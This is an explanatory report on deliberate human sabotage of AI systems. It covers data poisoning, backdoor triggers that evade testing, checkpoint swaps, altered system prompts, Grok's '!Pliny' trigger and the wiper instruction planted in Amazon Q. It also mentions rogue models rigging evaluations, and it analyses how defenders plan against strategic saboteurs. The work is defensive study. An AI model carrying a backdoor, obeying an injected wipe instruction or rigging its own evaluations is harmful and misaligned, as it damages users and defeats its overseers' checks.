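# Defending AI systems against human sabotage when the motive is unknown

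## What is sabotage of an AI system, and where can it strike?

Sabotage of an AI system is deliberate, unauthorised human action meant to degrade, corrupt or destroy the system or something it runs on. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model consists of weights, numbers that determine how it behaves. A training program sets them through many small adjustments as it processes an enormous body of data, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. An engineer who suspects tampering in ordinary software can at least read the code, but reading a model's weights mostly does not show what the model will do. Damage done early, for instance to the data, can therefore go unnoticed in the finished product.

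Government definitions of sabotage are general enough to apply fairly well to AI. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists deleting code to stop normal operations alongside damaging buildings and contaminating clean spaces. Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) also includes entering a site merely to disrupt its work. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and security professions, defines sabotage more narrowly as an insider's destruction of property with the specific intention of harming his or her own organisation or someone in it. That definition is too narrow for AI because it leaves out outsiders, quiet alterations that destroy nothing, and employees who corrupt a model out of conviction without wishing the company harm.

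### Accident, theft, misuse and machines acting alone

Accidents can do the same damage as sabotage, and the two can be hard to tell apart. CISA classes deliberate failure to follow maintenance or IT procedures as sabotage, and ignoring messages about security patches as negligence, but the two might look identical in a log. Flaws in a model can be just as ambiguous. Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, would drop its safety restrictions when a user typed "!Pliny", the name of a security researcher who publishes prompts for getting round such restrictions. Its training data, drawn partly from the social network X, was full of his material. A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Grok 4's response to "!Pliny" worked the same way, but Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, regards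 it as unintentional.

Theft is easier to distinguish from sabotage, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in working order. But theft can make later sabotage easier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who knows a model's weights and architecture can mount more powerful attacks on it.

Misuse means using a working model for a harmful purpose, such as getting help with a weapon, without damaging the model. NIST puts attacks of this sort in their own category. An attack counts as sabotage if it alters the model, regardless of the harm that follows. Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions is therefore misuse, but planting a trigger in the training data that switches the restrictions off on command is sabotage, even if the attacker's only aim was to misuse the model later.

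The last boundary is between human sabotage and harm that AI systems do on their own. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) treat "autonomous AI misbehavior" and insider threats as two separate routes to the same damage. They write that a rogue person or a rogue model could poison AI-generated training data, rig evaluations or corrupt the training code. Only the human route counts as sabotage here, even if the saboteur uses AI tools. Delaney and colleagues expect such tools to greatly increase the damage one malicious insider can do.

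### Intent, objective and motive

Suppose staff at an AI company find that a checkpoint is missing, and the logs show that someone deleted it on purpose. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training, and losing one without a backup can mean repeating the work that produced it. Intent is the decision to do the harmful act, as opposed to doing it by mistake. The immediate objective is what the act was supposed to achieve, here the loss of the checkpoint and a delay to the project. The motive is the reason behind it, which the logs don't record. An employee may be angry about a missed promotion, a rival may have paid an agent, or an activist may believe that nobody should build the model, but in each case the company has lost the same file and needs the same backup.

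A motive doesn't determine the objective either. The rival's agent might do better to leave the checkpoint in place and make it slightly worse, so that the company wastes months building on it.

Security analysts already distinguish motives from goals. OASIS Open (2025), the standards body behind STIX, a common format for exchanging information about cyber threats, lists them as separate characteristics of a threat actor. An analyst can therefore describe an actor when only one is known, as is common. CISA is less careful, describing intentional insider threats as acts done for personal benefit or out of a personal grievance, which fits an angry employee but hardly an activist. A definition that depends on motive is of little use to a defender who does not know the motive.

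CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including contractors, custodians and repair people. Its term "insider threat" covers carelessness and honest mistakes as well as malice. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the agency's revised guide adds material on AI, remote work, visitor screening and involuntary departures. In the narrower sense that matters for sabotage, an insider is a person who misuses access that the organisation gave them. A foreign operative who logs in with a stolen password is therefore an outsider, even though the records show an employee's name.

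### From public data to the power supply

Training a large model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns by predicting the next fragment of text across a vast collection, much of it gathered from the public internet. A saboteur can attack this stage by data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the training data to make the model worse or make it behave as the attacker wishes. The saboteur needs only somewhere to publish, not access to the company. However, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that the attacker cannot control whether the poisoned text survives the company's filters or has the intended effect. Some datasets allow more precise attacks. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes image collections that hold only web addresses, not the images. Whoever controls one of those addresses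 can change the image after the compilers have listed it.

The next stage is post-training, which uses smaller and mostly private datasets to shape how the model behaves. In the pipeline that NIST uses as its example, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate. They then compare different answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. A saboteur could corrupt the sample answers, the comparisons or the scoring, but would generally need the access of an employee or a data supplier. But if a company trains on its users' feedback, outsiders can coax bad answers out of the model and give them a thumbs-up. Insiders still have the advantage of being able to study the filters before writing poisoned data. They also add it late in training, whereas post-training may undo what an outsider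 slipped into the web data months earlier.

Saboteurs can also target the training code. Someone with permission to change it, or someone who maintains an outside software library it relies on, could add faults that slow the training or spoil its result. NIST names the random number generator as one component an attacker might modify, and few people would think to look there. Banerjee and Aarne raise a subtler possibility, in which the saboteur replaces the program that filters the training data with a less accurate one. Data poisoned by other people could then get through without the saboteur having to poison any.

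The training program saves checkpoints as it runs, and anyone who can write to the storage that holds them can delete them or substitute altered copies. Crude alterations are easy to find. Weights set to zero are visible to anyone who inspects them, and adding random noise makes the model's error rise suddenly, which engineers can see by comparing it with the records of earlier checkpoints. Banerjee cautions, it seems rightly, that having the information to detect an attack doesn't mean developers will look at it. He would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the check.

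The finished weights then sit in storage until servers load them. An attacker with access to the storage or to the systems that deploy models could replace the weights with a poisoned version they trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. Carefully controlling the training data doesn't prevent it, because the attacker never touches that data.

Serving software runs the model for its users and usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, before whatever the user types. A person who can edit the deployment settings can rewrite those instructions without changing the model's weights, and the new prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor planted earlier. Outsiders can also attack at this stage. NIST describes attacks in which a user with no special access sends inputs that make a model consume far more energy and respond more slowly.

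All of this runs on specialised chips. To break or tamper with them, a saboteur needs a technician's access to the machines or a place in the supply chain. A person with a badge and a reason to be in the building that houses them, such as the custodians and repair people CISA mentions, could damage its cooling, cabling or doors. Power lines and substations may stand outside the fence, so a saboteur might be able to cut the power without any access to the company.

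Strangers can reach the public data at one end of the chain and perhaps the power lines at the other, but reaching most of the points in between requires an insider or someone who can pass for one.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security protects three properties of a system. Confidentiality means keeping secrets secret. Integrity means that nobody has secretly or improperly altered the model, its data or its code. Availability means that the system works when people need it. In the example of the lost checkpoint, copying the file would breach confidentiality, altering it would breach integrity, and deleting it would attack availability. Sabotage targets integrity and availability. Confidentiality matters mainly because a breach can help a saboteur, who can write more effective poisoned data if he has seen how the filters work.

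The same attack can fall under different headings in different sources. If an attacker fills the training data with so much rubbish that the model becomes useless, NIST counts this poisoning as an attack on availability, because users lose a working service. Banerjee and Aarne would count it as an attack on integrity, because someone has tampered with the model. Both classifications are valid, but NIST sorts by the result and Banerjee and Aarne by what the attacker has altered. This difference matters when comparing figures or defences from the two.

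Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the neglected one of the three. They argue that companies will protect availability anyway, because outages lose them revenue and customers, and that confidentiality has received growing attention since the research organisation RAND published a framework for securing model weights. The argument about availability is convincing for everyday outages but weaker for a deliberate attack on a data centre, which most companies will never have experienced and may not have budgeted for.

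### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of attack on a model's integrity. *Model sabotage* degrades the model by making it less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or more expensive to run. *Model subversion* makes the model itself serve the attacker. They consider model sabotage relatively easy to detect because a degraded model scores worse on capability tests, though Banerjee concedes elsewhere that an attack might hurt performance in real use without lowering test scores. Even a drop in scores may not show where the damage came from.

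Subversion comes in several grades. The mildest is a systematic political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, but the rarer the trigger, the less damage it does. If a coding model writes insecure code only when it reads the text "var_47", testers will probably never find the fault, but it will affect only software that contains that text. A trigger that fires on all American code would do far more damage and be much more likely to show up in testing.

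The most serious kind is a secret loyalty, a planted disposition to serve one party's interests covertly, without needing a trigger. It may be planted in the same way as a backdoor, but it requires a model capable enough to pursue that party's interests across many situations and hide that it is doing so. Banerjee and Aarne judged, when they wrote, that models were not yet capable of this but might soon be.

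Banerjee and Aarne's report sets aside attacks on the training infrastructure, such as bugs introduced to slow a company down, though they call these quite plausible. NIST likewise leaves attacks on the underlying computer platforms to older cybersecurity taxonomies. In this report, "sabotage" covers degradation, subversion and attacks on infrastructure. The difference between degradation and subversion depends on what the attacker wanted the model to do, which the defender may not know. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage its target. This failure fits both categories, since the drone has lost a capability and is serving the enemy. An engineer who sees it malfunction on a test range cannot yet tell whether anyone intended either result.

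## Who has sabotaged AI systems so far, and why?

The fullest public account of alleged insider sabotage in AI development comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance accuses a former intern, who denies wrongdoing. Outsiders have also attacked AI systems, and some have publicly explained why, though their explanations are hard to check.

### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu was an intern in ByteDance's commercial products and technology department in 2024. The company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July to disrupt model training. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) cites a company report of 5 November for this allegation. Tian would not have needed to break in, because the training tasks belonged to his own team. ByteDance dismissed him in August and publicly confirmed the dismissal in October, after stories about the affair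 had spread on Chinese social media.

The size of the damage is in dispute. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes posts claiming that the intern had injected code into a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs) and caused up to $10 million in damage. Other rumours mentioned more than 8,000 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that the intern's actions had not affected its online business, its commercial projects or its large models. The article's headline still gives the $10 million as fact, although the posts are its only source. When ByteDance sued, it asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), about a ninth of the $10 million. This is probably the better guide, because a company has much less reason to play down its losses in court than in public,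 though it is still a claimant's figure.

It is also unclear what he allegedly attacked. The reporters Mo and Goh, citing the state-owned newspaper Legal Weekly, describe the target as infrastructure for training large language models. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company's internal disciplinary notice referred to model training for a research project. Chen's version fits better with the company's assurance about its large models. Tian's department also researched image generation, so the project may not have involved a language model.

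The same notice gave his motive as dissatisfaction with how the team allocated its resources, but this is the accuser's inference. Chen adds that Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigations, a detail that comes from an unnamed source inside the company. Even if Tian did have this grievance, it doesn't establish what he wanted to achieve. An intern short of computing time might wreck his colleagues' training runs to punish them or to free chips for his own work. Someone who wanted the chips might stop once he had them, while someone who wanted revenge might not.

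ByteDance reported Tian to his university and to two Chinese industry alliances, one for business integrity and one against corporate fraud. It then sued him, and Mo and Goh call it unusual to sue an intern and to seek such a large sum. Besides the 8 million yuan, ByteDance asked for 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November 2024. About a week later, Yicai Global reported that a paper on image generation with Tian as its first author had won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. His co-authors worked in the department he was accused of sabotaging. No judgment in the lawsuit seems to have become public.

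None of these reports explains how ByteDance discovered the tampering. Some social media posts claimed that the culprit had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". If so, staff knew for some time that something was wrong before they knew that a colleague was causing it.

### Changes to prompts and coding tools

Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, is available as an extension to VS Code, a popular program for writing software. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by July 2025. That month, a hacker added an instruction to its code telling the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete the user's files and cloud resources.

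In SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker says they submitted a pull request (a proposed change to open-source code) on 13 July and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the system that builds the extension had wider permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to put code straight into the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

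The malicious code reached users, but a syntax error kept it from running, and AWS found no harm to any customer. The altered version had still passed Amazon's verification and stayed available for two days, according to Fortune (2025). AWS says it responded to a report from outside security researchers. It published a notice on 23 July, six days after the release and some hours after 404 Media published *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker had spoken to 404 Media's reporters for the article.

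The hacker said they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater" and claimed to have made the wiping instruction defective on purpose, as a warning, to see whether the company would admit to its poor security. The syntax error is consistent with that story, but equally consistent with a real attempt at destruction that the hacker bungled and then explained away, so the intent remains uncertain. To repair the damage, AWS revoked the credentials, removed the code and released a new version, none of which required knowing the hacker's intent.

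xAI's chatbot Grok underwent unauthorised changes to its system prompt in February and again in May 2025. Putting the old text back undoes an edit of this sort. Whether such an edit is sabotage depends on what the person who made it was trying to do. Someone who wanted to corrupt Grok's answers would be a saboteur. An employee who skipped the approval process in the belief that he was improving them would have broken a rule, perhaps with equally bad results.

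Defenders know even less about a case from outside AI, the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, an open-source tool for compressing data. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it or what they wanted it for. Both this attacker and Amazon's worked through open-source code, but only Amazon's gave an explanation. It would be a mistake for a company to wait for an explanation before acting.

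### Poison in public data

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in 2026, openly wants to do harm. Futurism reported that its website endorses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species and announces a wish "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project supplies links that website owners can hide from readers in their pages. Crawlers that collect training data follow these links to a practically endless supply of faulty text and code.

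In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked samples of the service's code by hand and found made-up facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of them. They then ran the code through the public filtering process used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model. It let through 93.6% of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the code-hosting site GitHub. The rates are close because the filters check a document's form but not whether its content is correct.

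Some of this material has already reached sources of training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents produced by Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers build training datasets. Tarpits are programs that trap crawlers in a maze of generated pages to waste their time. One tarpit page had also got into FineWeb, a finished dataset. The motive in this case is public, but the damage hasn't been measured. The documents are a tiny fraction of the billions of pages in the archive, and their presence doesn't show that any model has become worse.

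People dispute the intent behind the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that have published millions of pro-Russian articles. Some researchers suspect that its operators write for AI crawlers more than for people. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, reports that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew what models say about subjects important to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training data.

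Banerjee is more doubtful. He had found no good evidence that the articles were reaching training data and changing how models behave, and he cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation. The researchers attributed those answers less to deliberate manipulation than to "data voids", obscure topics with so little reliable coverage that a chatbot searching the web finds hardly anything except the Pravda sites. DFRLab's count weakens Banerjee's first point, since the articles are now at least in Common Crawl. But it doesn't show that anyone was trying to corrupt models, because a propagandist who simply published as much as possible for human readers would put the same articles there.

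The table compares the cases for which there is enough detail.

| Case | Access used | Damage | How it came to light | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern's access to his team's training code (alleged) | Wasted computing; the company claims 8 million yuan and denies larger figures | Method of discovery not public; the company confirmed the dismissal after rumours spread | Inferred by the employer: a grievance over resources. The accused denies the act |
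| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An access token with excessive permissions | None to customers, according to AWS; the code reached users but failed to run | Reports from outside researchers; the hacker also spoke to the press | Admitted: to expose poor security. Whether the hacker meant the code to fail is uncertain |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Public websites | Faulty text and code available to crawlers; no measured harm to a model | The project announced itself | Admitted: to damage AI, as a threat to humanity |
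| Pravda network | Public websites | About 40,000 English-language articles in Common Crawl; effect on models disputed | Outside researchers | Never established: the propaganda is plain, an aim of corrupting models is not |

These cases are digital; arson and drone strikes against data centres have a separate history. There seem to have been no further insider cases in late 2026, except possibly that of the engineer in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), who was accused of spying rather than sabotage.

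### Motives in larger samples

A few cases can show that a motive occurs but not how common it is. Surveys cover more people but tend to use the word "sabotage" loosely. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* reports on a survey of 1,200 employees in the UK, the US and Europe, in which 29% had engaged in what the survey called sabotage. The figure was 44% among the youngest workers. The most common reason, given by 30%, was not wanting to be replaced by AI, while 26% thought the tools diminished their value and creativity and 20% complained of extra work.

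The headline number is of little use for estimating real sabotage because it includes people who opted out of AI training courses, ignored company guidelines or just declined to use the tools. A few respondents had tampered with performance figures to make an AI tool look worse than it was. This is closer to real sabotage, since it corrupts the evidence the company uses to judge the system, but ITPro gives no separate share for it. Writer, one of the two organisations behind the survey, also sells generative AI to businesses, so it has an interest in how companies see resistance to the technology. The survey does suggest that fear for one's job and resentment of the technology are widespread among people who have some access to AI systems, but it doesn't measure how many of them would damage one.

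Zhang and colleagues studied a larger sample of people hostile to AI, most of whom presumably have no inside access. They collected 931,640 Reddit posts made from November 2022 to June 2026 in 21 communities devoted to the conflict over AI and four general ones, and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or said they had taken. In the communities devoted to the conflict, 55.8% of the actions were aimed at web crawling or training data, but only 4.6% involved data poisoning. Image cloaking was much more common. Artists who use it alter their pictures slightly so that models can't learn properly from them.

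Saboteurs are hard to count by their actions alone, because people cloak their pictures for different reasons. Artists object to AI companies copying their style and using their work without consent, and many who cloak their pictures may only want to protect their own work. Others may want to damage the model. Nightshade, a tool that can corrupt how an image generator responds to particular words, had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release, and those who downloaded it may have had either motive or both.

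Reddit communities that directed more of their abuse at supporters of AI discussed cloaking, poisoning and tarpits more often. Within a single community, however, members who posted about such actions were less likely than other members to write toxic posts. This is weak evidence about insiders, because Reddit users are not employees and posting about an action is not the same as carrying it out. It is still a reason not to treat angry talk as a reliable sign of sabotage.

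### The sabotage that nobody hears about

Most of the cases in the table became public because someone talked. The hacker in the Amazon case spoke to journalists, Poison Fountain published its aims on a website, and ByteDance confirmed its case after rumours had spread. If both the saboteur and the victim keep quiet, the case will be missing from any sample.

A case of sabotage becomes public only if staff notice a fault, realise that somebody caused it on purpose, and then tell the outside world or fail to keep it secret. Staff are more likely to investigate a crashed training run than a model that turns out slightly worse than hoped, which looks like an ordinary disappointment in research. The public record will therefore overrepresent crude attacks and attackers who wanted publicity.

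Banerjee notes that in sabotage between states, victims are reluctant to admit that someone has compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to publicize it. He could name only two successful operations against another state's technology. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the US and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while the operators' instruments kept showing normal readings. Both operations were designed to look like the victim's own technical problems. Neither targeted AI, but such problems are common in AI training, so sabotage could be hidden among them there too.

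The effect on what we believe about motives can be large. Let *g* be the true share of saboteurs who act out of a grievance, and let the rest be agents of a state. If a grievance case becomes public with probability *p* and a state case with probability *q*, the share of grievance cases in the public record will be

*gp* / (*gp* + (1 − *g*)*q*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are as many grievance cases as state cases, and that half of the grievance cases become public but only one in twenty of the state cases do. The formula then gives 0.25 / 0.275, or about 91%. Anyone reading the public record would conclude that nearly all saboteurs are disgruntled employees, when only half are.

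The absence of known state attacks on AI developers is also only weak evidence that there have been none. If states had carried out ten covert attacks, and each independently had a one-in-twenty chance of becoming public, the probability that we would have heard of none of them would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The evidence would be stronger if each attack were more likely to become public.

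The record may also include cases that were not sabotage. A company with an embarrassing failure to explain may find it easier to blame a rogue employee than to admit that its systems were badly run. There is no sign that ByteDance did this, but the public case against Tian comes entirely from the company, both directly and through reporters.

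## How does planning against saboteurs differ from planning for accidents?

Engineers usually plan for accidents by estimating how often each kind of failure will happen and how much harm it will do, then spending money where it reduces the expected harm most. The formal version is probabilistic risk assessment, which began with the study of nuclear reactor accidents. An AI company could use it to decide whether to buy spare disks or spare fans. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the method to terrorism. DHS multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack would do.

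Risk analysts have disagreed about whether to model terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events. A committee of the US National Academies objected to the Department of Homeland Security doing so in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), and Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that it could make things worse. None of them was writing about AI, but an AI company also has to divide a limited budget among many targets without knowing which one somebody will attack.

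### The attacker reacts to the defence

A saboteur can look at what a company has protected and attack something else, whereas buying spare fans doesn't make the disks more likely to fail. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. If an AI company had ranked tampering with the training code first and tampering with the random number generator third, he would tamper with the random number generator.

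An attacker who sees the experts' ranking of possible attacks might avoid the ones they think most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking a poor guide to what he tries. If he doubts his own judgement, he might instead choose the attack they rank highest, and the ranking would then predict his choice even if the company had drawn it up at random. The experts' estimates may be identical in both cases, so their accuracy depends on how the attacker makes decisions. In both cases he has to see the ranking, which is fairly hard for an outsider but not for an employee.

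Attackers can also respond to visible defences. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled an attacker who chooses how much effort to make, and found that stronger defences can lead him to make more effort or less. For example, a rival might be paying a data supplier to slip poisoned examples into a model's training set. If the company improves its filters, the supplier may work harder to get past them, which makes the filters less valuable than the company expected, or may give up because the job is no longer worth the effort, which makes them more valuable.

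Zhuang and Bier intend the model to give general insight, not to set budgets. It assumes that each side knows what the other values, but a company facing an unknown saboteur does not know what the saboteur values. They expect their results would not change much without this assumption, because earlier work on defenders who were unsure of the attacker's values found only some extra hedging. That supports the direction of the effects, but it gives little help in predicting how a particular saboteur will respond.

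### What the attacker can find out first

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the defender keeps every estimate secret. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 0.3 probability of success, or plan B, which has a 0.6 probability, but not both. Both sides know these figures. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts deaths from either attack to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he chooses whichever plan looks more likely to work.

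If the saboteur can learn nothing more, he chooses B. The defender should then guard B alone, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 from splitting the defence.

If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he uses B when it will (probability 0.6) and otherwise switches to A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Guarding B alone still saves only 540,000 lives, because it does nothing against A. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 lives when he uses B, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 when he switches to A. The total is 576,000, so the defender should split the budget.

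The table adds a third case, in which the attacker can learn about both plans and uses A if both would work. Brown and Cox give the attack probabilities for all three cases, and the savings follow from the same arithmetic.

| What the attacker can learn first | Probability that he tries A | Probability that he tries B | Lives saved by guarding B alone | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
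| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Brown and Cox call the possible attack probabilities an uncertainty set, because all of them fit what the defender knows. (At one point they give the probabilities for A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but the 1 must be a slip, since their list has 0.) They recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

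In AI development, a saboteur might poison the training data or alter the training code. An employee who can run the company's data filter on his own files can learn whether poisoned data would get through before he takes any risk, and can turn to the code if it wouldn't. A stranger who posts poisoned text on a website can't test it first. The company might therefore be right to concentrate on protecting the data if it fears strangers, but wrong if it fears its own staff, even if its estimates of how easy each attack is are the same in both cases.

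The attacker's research matters only if it can change his choice. Brown and Cox also consider weaker research that moves B's chances to either 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to either 0.25 or 0.35. B remains the better plan whatever he learns, so guarding B alone is again correct. If the defender doesn't know whether the attacker can test B, splitting saves more on average only if the probability that he can is above 62.5%.

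Their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans seems mistaken, or at least badly put. They reason that he sometimes finds that neither plan will work and gives up. This does lower the probability of an attack from 1 to 0.72, but every attack he makes then succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is also 0.72, compared with 0.6 when he knows nothing. A company that let employees test its filters freely, hoping to discourage sabotage, might see fewer attempts but more damage.

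### Concentrating and spreading

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to protect a set of sites against chance and against a strategic opponent. A defender facing chance should concentrate money on the priority sites where it has the greatest effect, while a defender facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk matches neither solution.

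An example with invented numbers shows why. An incident at a company's checkpoint storage would cost $100 million, and one in its data pipeline $70 million. Each $1 million spent on protection reduces the possible loss by $10 million at the storage or $5 million in the pipeline. The company has $6 million to spend. If accidents are equally likely in both places, the company should spend it all on storage. The possible losses are then $40 million at the storage and $70 million in the pipeline, an average of $55 million.

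A saboteur who wanted to do as much damage as possible would then attack the pipeline, costing the company $70 million. If the company instead spent $4 million on storage and $2 million on the pipeline, it would lose $60 million whichever was hit. This would raise the average cost of an accident by $5 million but lower the worst loss by $10 million. Dividing the budget in proportion to the original losses does worse than the best plan for accidents, with an average loss of about $61 million, and worse than the best plan for sabotage, with a worst loss of about $65 million.

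The $60 million limit doesn't depend on the saboteur's motive. An employee with a grudge against the storage team may attack the storage even when attacking the pipeline would do more damage, and the company still loses no more than $60 million.

The attacker's objective matters in Brown and Cox's example, which assumes that he cares only about success. If he instead wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defences, he would switch to A if the defender guarded only B, and the expected deaths would be 300,000. If the defender split the defences, the attacker would choose B, and the expected deaths would be 120,000. Splitting is therefore better against this attacker, even if he can do no research.

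### Choosing the moment and breaking the backups

Suppose a company's check on new checkpoints is down on 1% of days, at random. A file corrupted by a faulty disk then has a 1% chance of arriving while the check is down. But an insider who can see whether the check is running can wait until it isn't. The chance that it will be down at least once in 300 days is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The insider might not have to wait that long if the team tends to skip checks just before a launch.

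Brown and Cox make the same point about an attacker who acts only on days when his chance of success is above some threshold. Patient attackers set the threshold high, so they wait longer and are more likely to succeed when they act. The "probability that the attack succeeds" in the DHS formula therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defence.

One remedy is to make security harder to predict. According to *A comparison of Project Servator and routine stop and search outcomes*, offenders look for "windows of vulnerability", and Project Servator, a policing scheme used in the City of London, is meant to stop terrorists from predicting when and where they will meet security officers. An AI company could recheck its stored checkpoints at random times. This would probably find no more disk errors than a fixed schedule, but an insider could no longer be sure of having time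 to hide the tampering.

Attackers can also defeat backups that work well against accidents. Cloud companies keep copies in separate places because several are unlikely to fail at once. If each of three sites had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. This calculation is invalid if the same person can attack two sites on the same day.

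Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, set apart but within 100 kilometres of each other. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The UAE strikes disabled two of the region's three zones, but AWS had designed the system to survive the loss of one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. The third zone also had some trouble because some of its services depended on the damaged zones, according to an AWS notice quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*.

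InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported in September, months after the military strikes, that AWS could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region, where several zones were damaged. A company with all its checkpoints in Bahrain could have followed the usual advice to use more than one zone and still lost them. The strikes hit general cloud computing, and there is no sign that AI models were the target. But using separate zones would also do little to protect checkpoints from a saboteur who had the password to all of the zones.

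### Hiding from tests

Testing is good at finding faults that occur at random. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that it passes 10,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 0.03%. An engineer who sees 10,000 clean tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use.

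A saboteur who plants a backdoor chooses which input will cause the failure. He picks a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include, and he or an accomplice enters it later. Even a three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could be any of 125 trillion sequences. If testers tried 10,000 of them at random, their chance of finding the right one would be about one in 12.5 billion. The model could pass every test and still fail whenever someone entered the trigger. The 0.03% figure would still be correct for ordinary inputs, but it wouldn't apply to the inputs the saboteur intends to use.

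More tests of the same kind hardly help to find the trigger. A million clean results would lower the upper limit on the rate of ordinary failures to about 0.0003%, but the chance of having hit the three-word trigger would still be only about one in 125 million. Testers who have some idea of what the trigger looks like can do much better, but they are then relying on a guess about the saboteur rather than on the number of tests.

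### Machines that lie

Training a large model takes many machines, which have to agree on simple facts such as which checkpoint is the latest. A machine can fail by crashing, which means it stops, or through a Byzantine fault, which means it may do anything, including send different false messages to different machines. Hardware and software errors occasionally cause Byzantine faults, but a saboteur who controls a machine can cause them whenever he likes.

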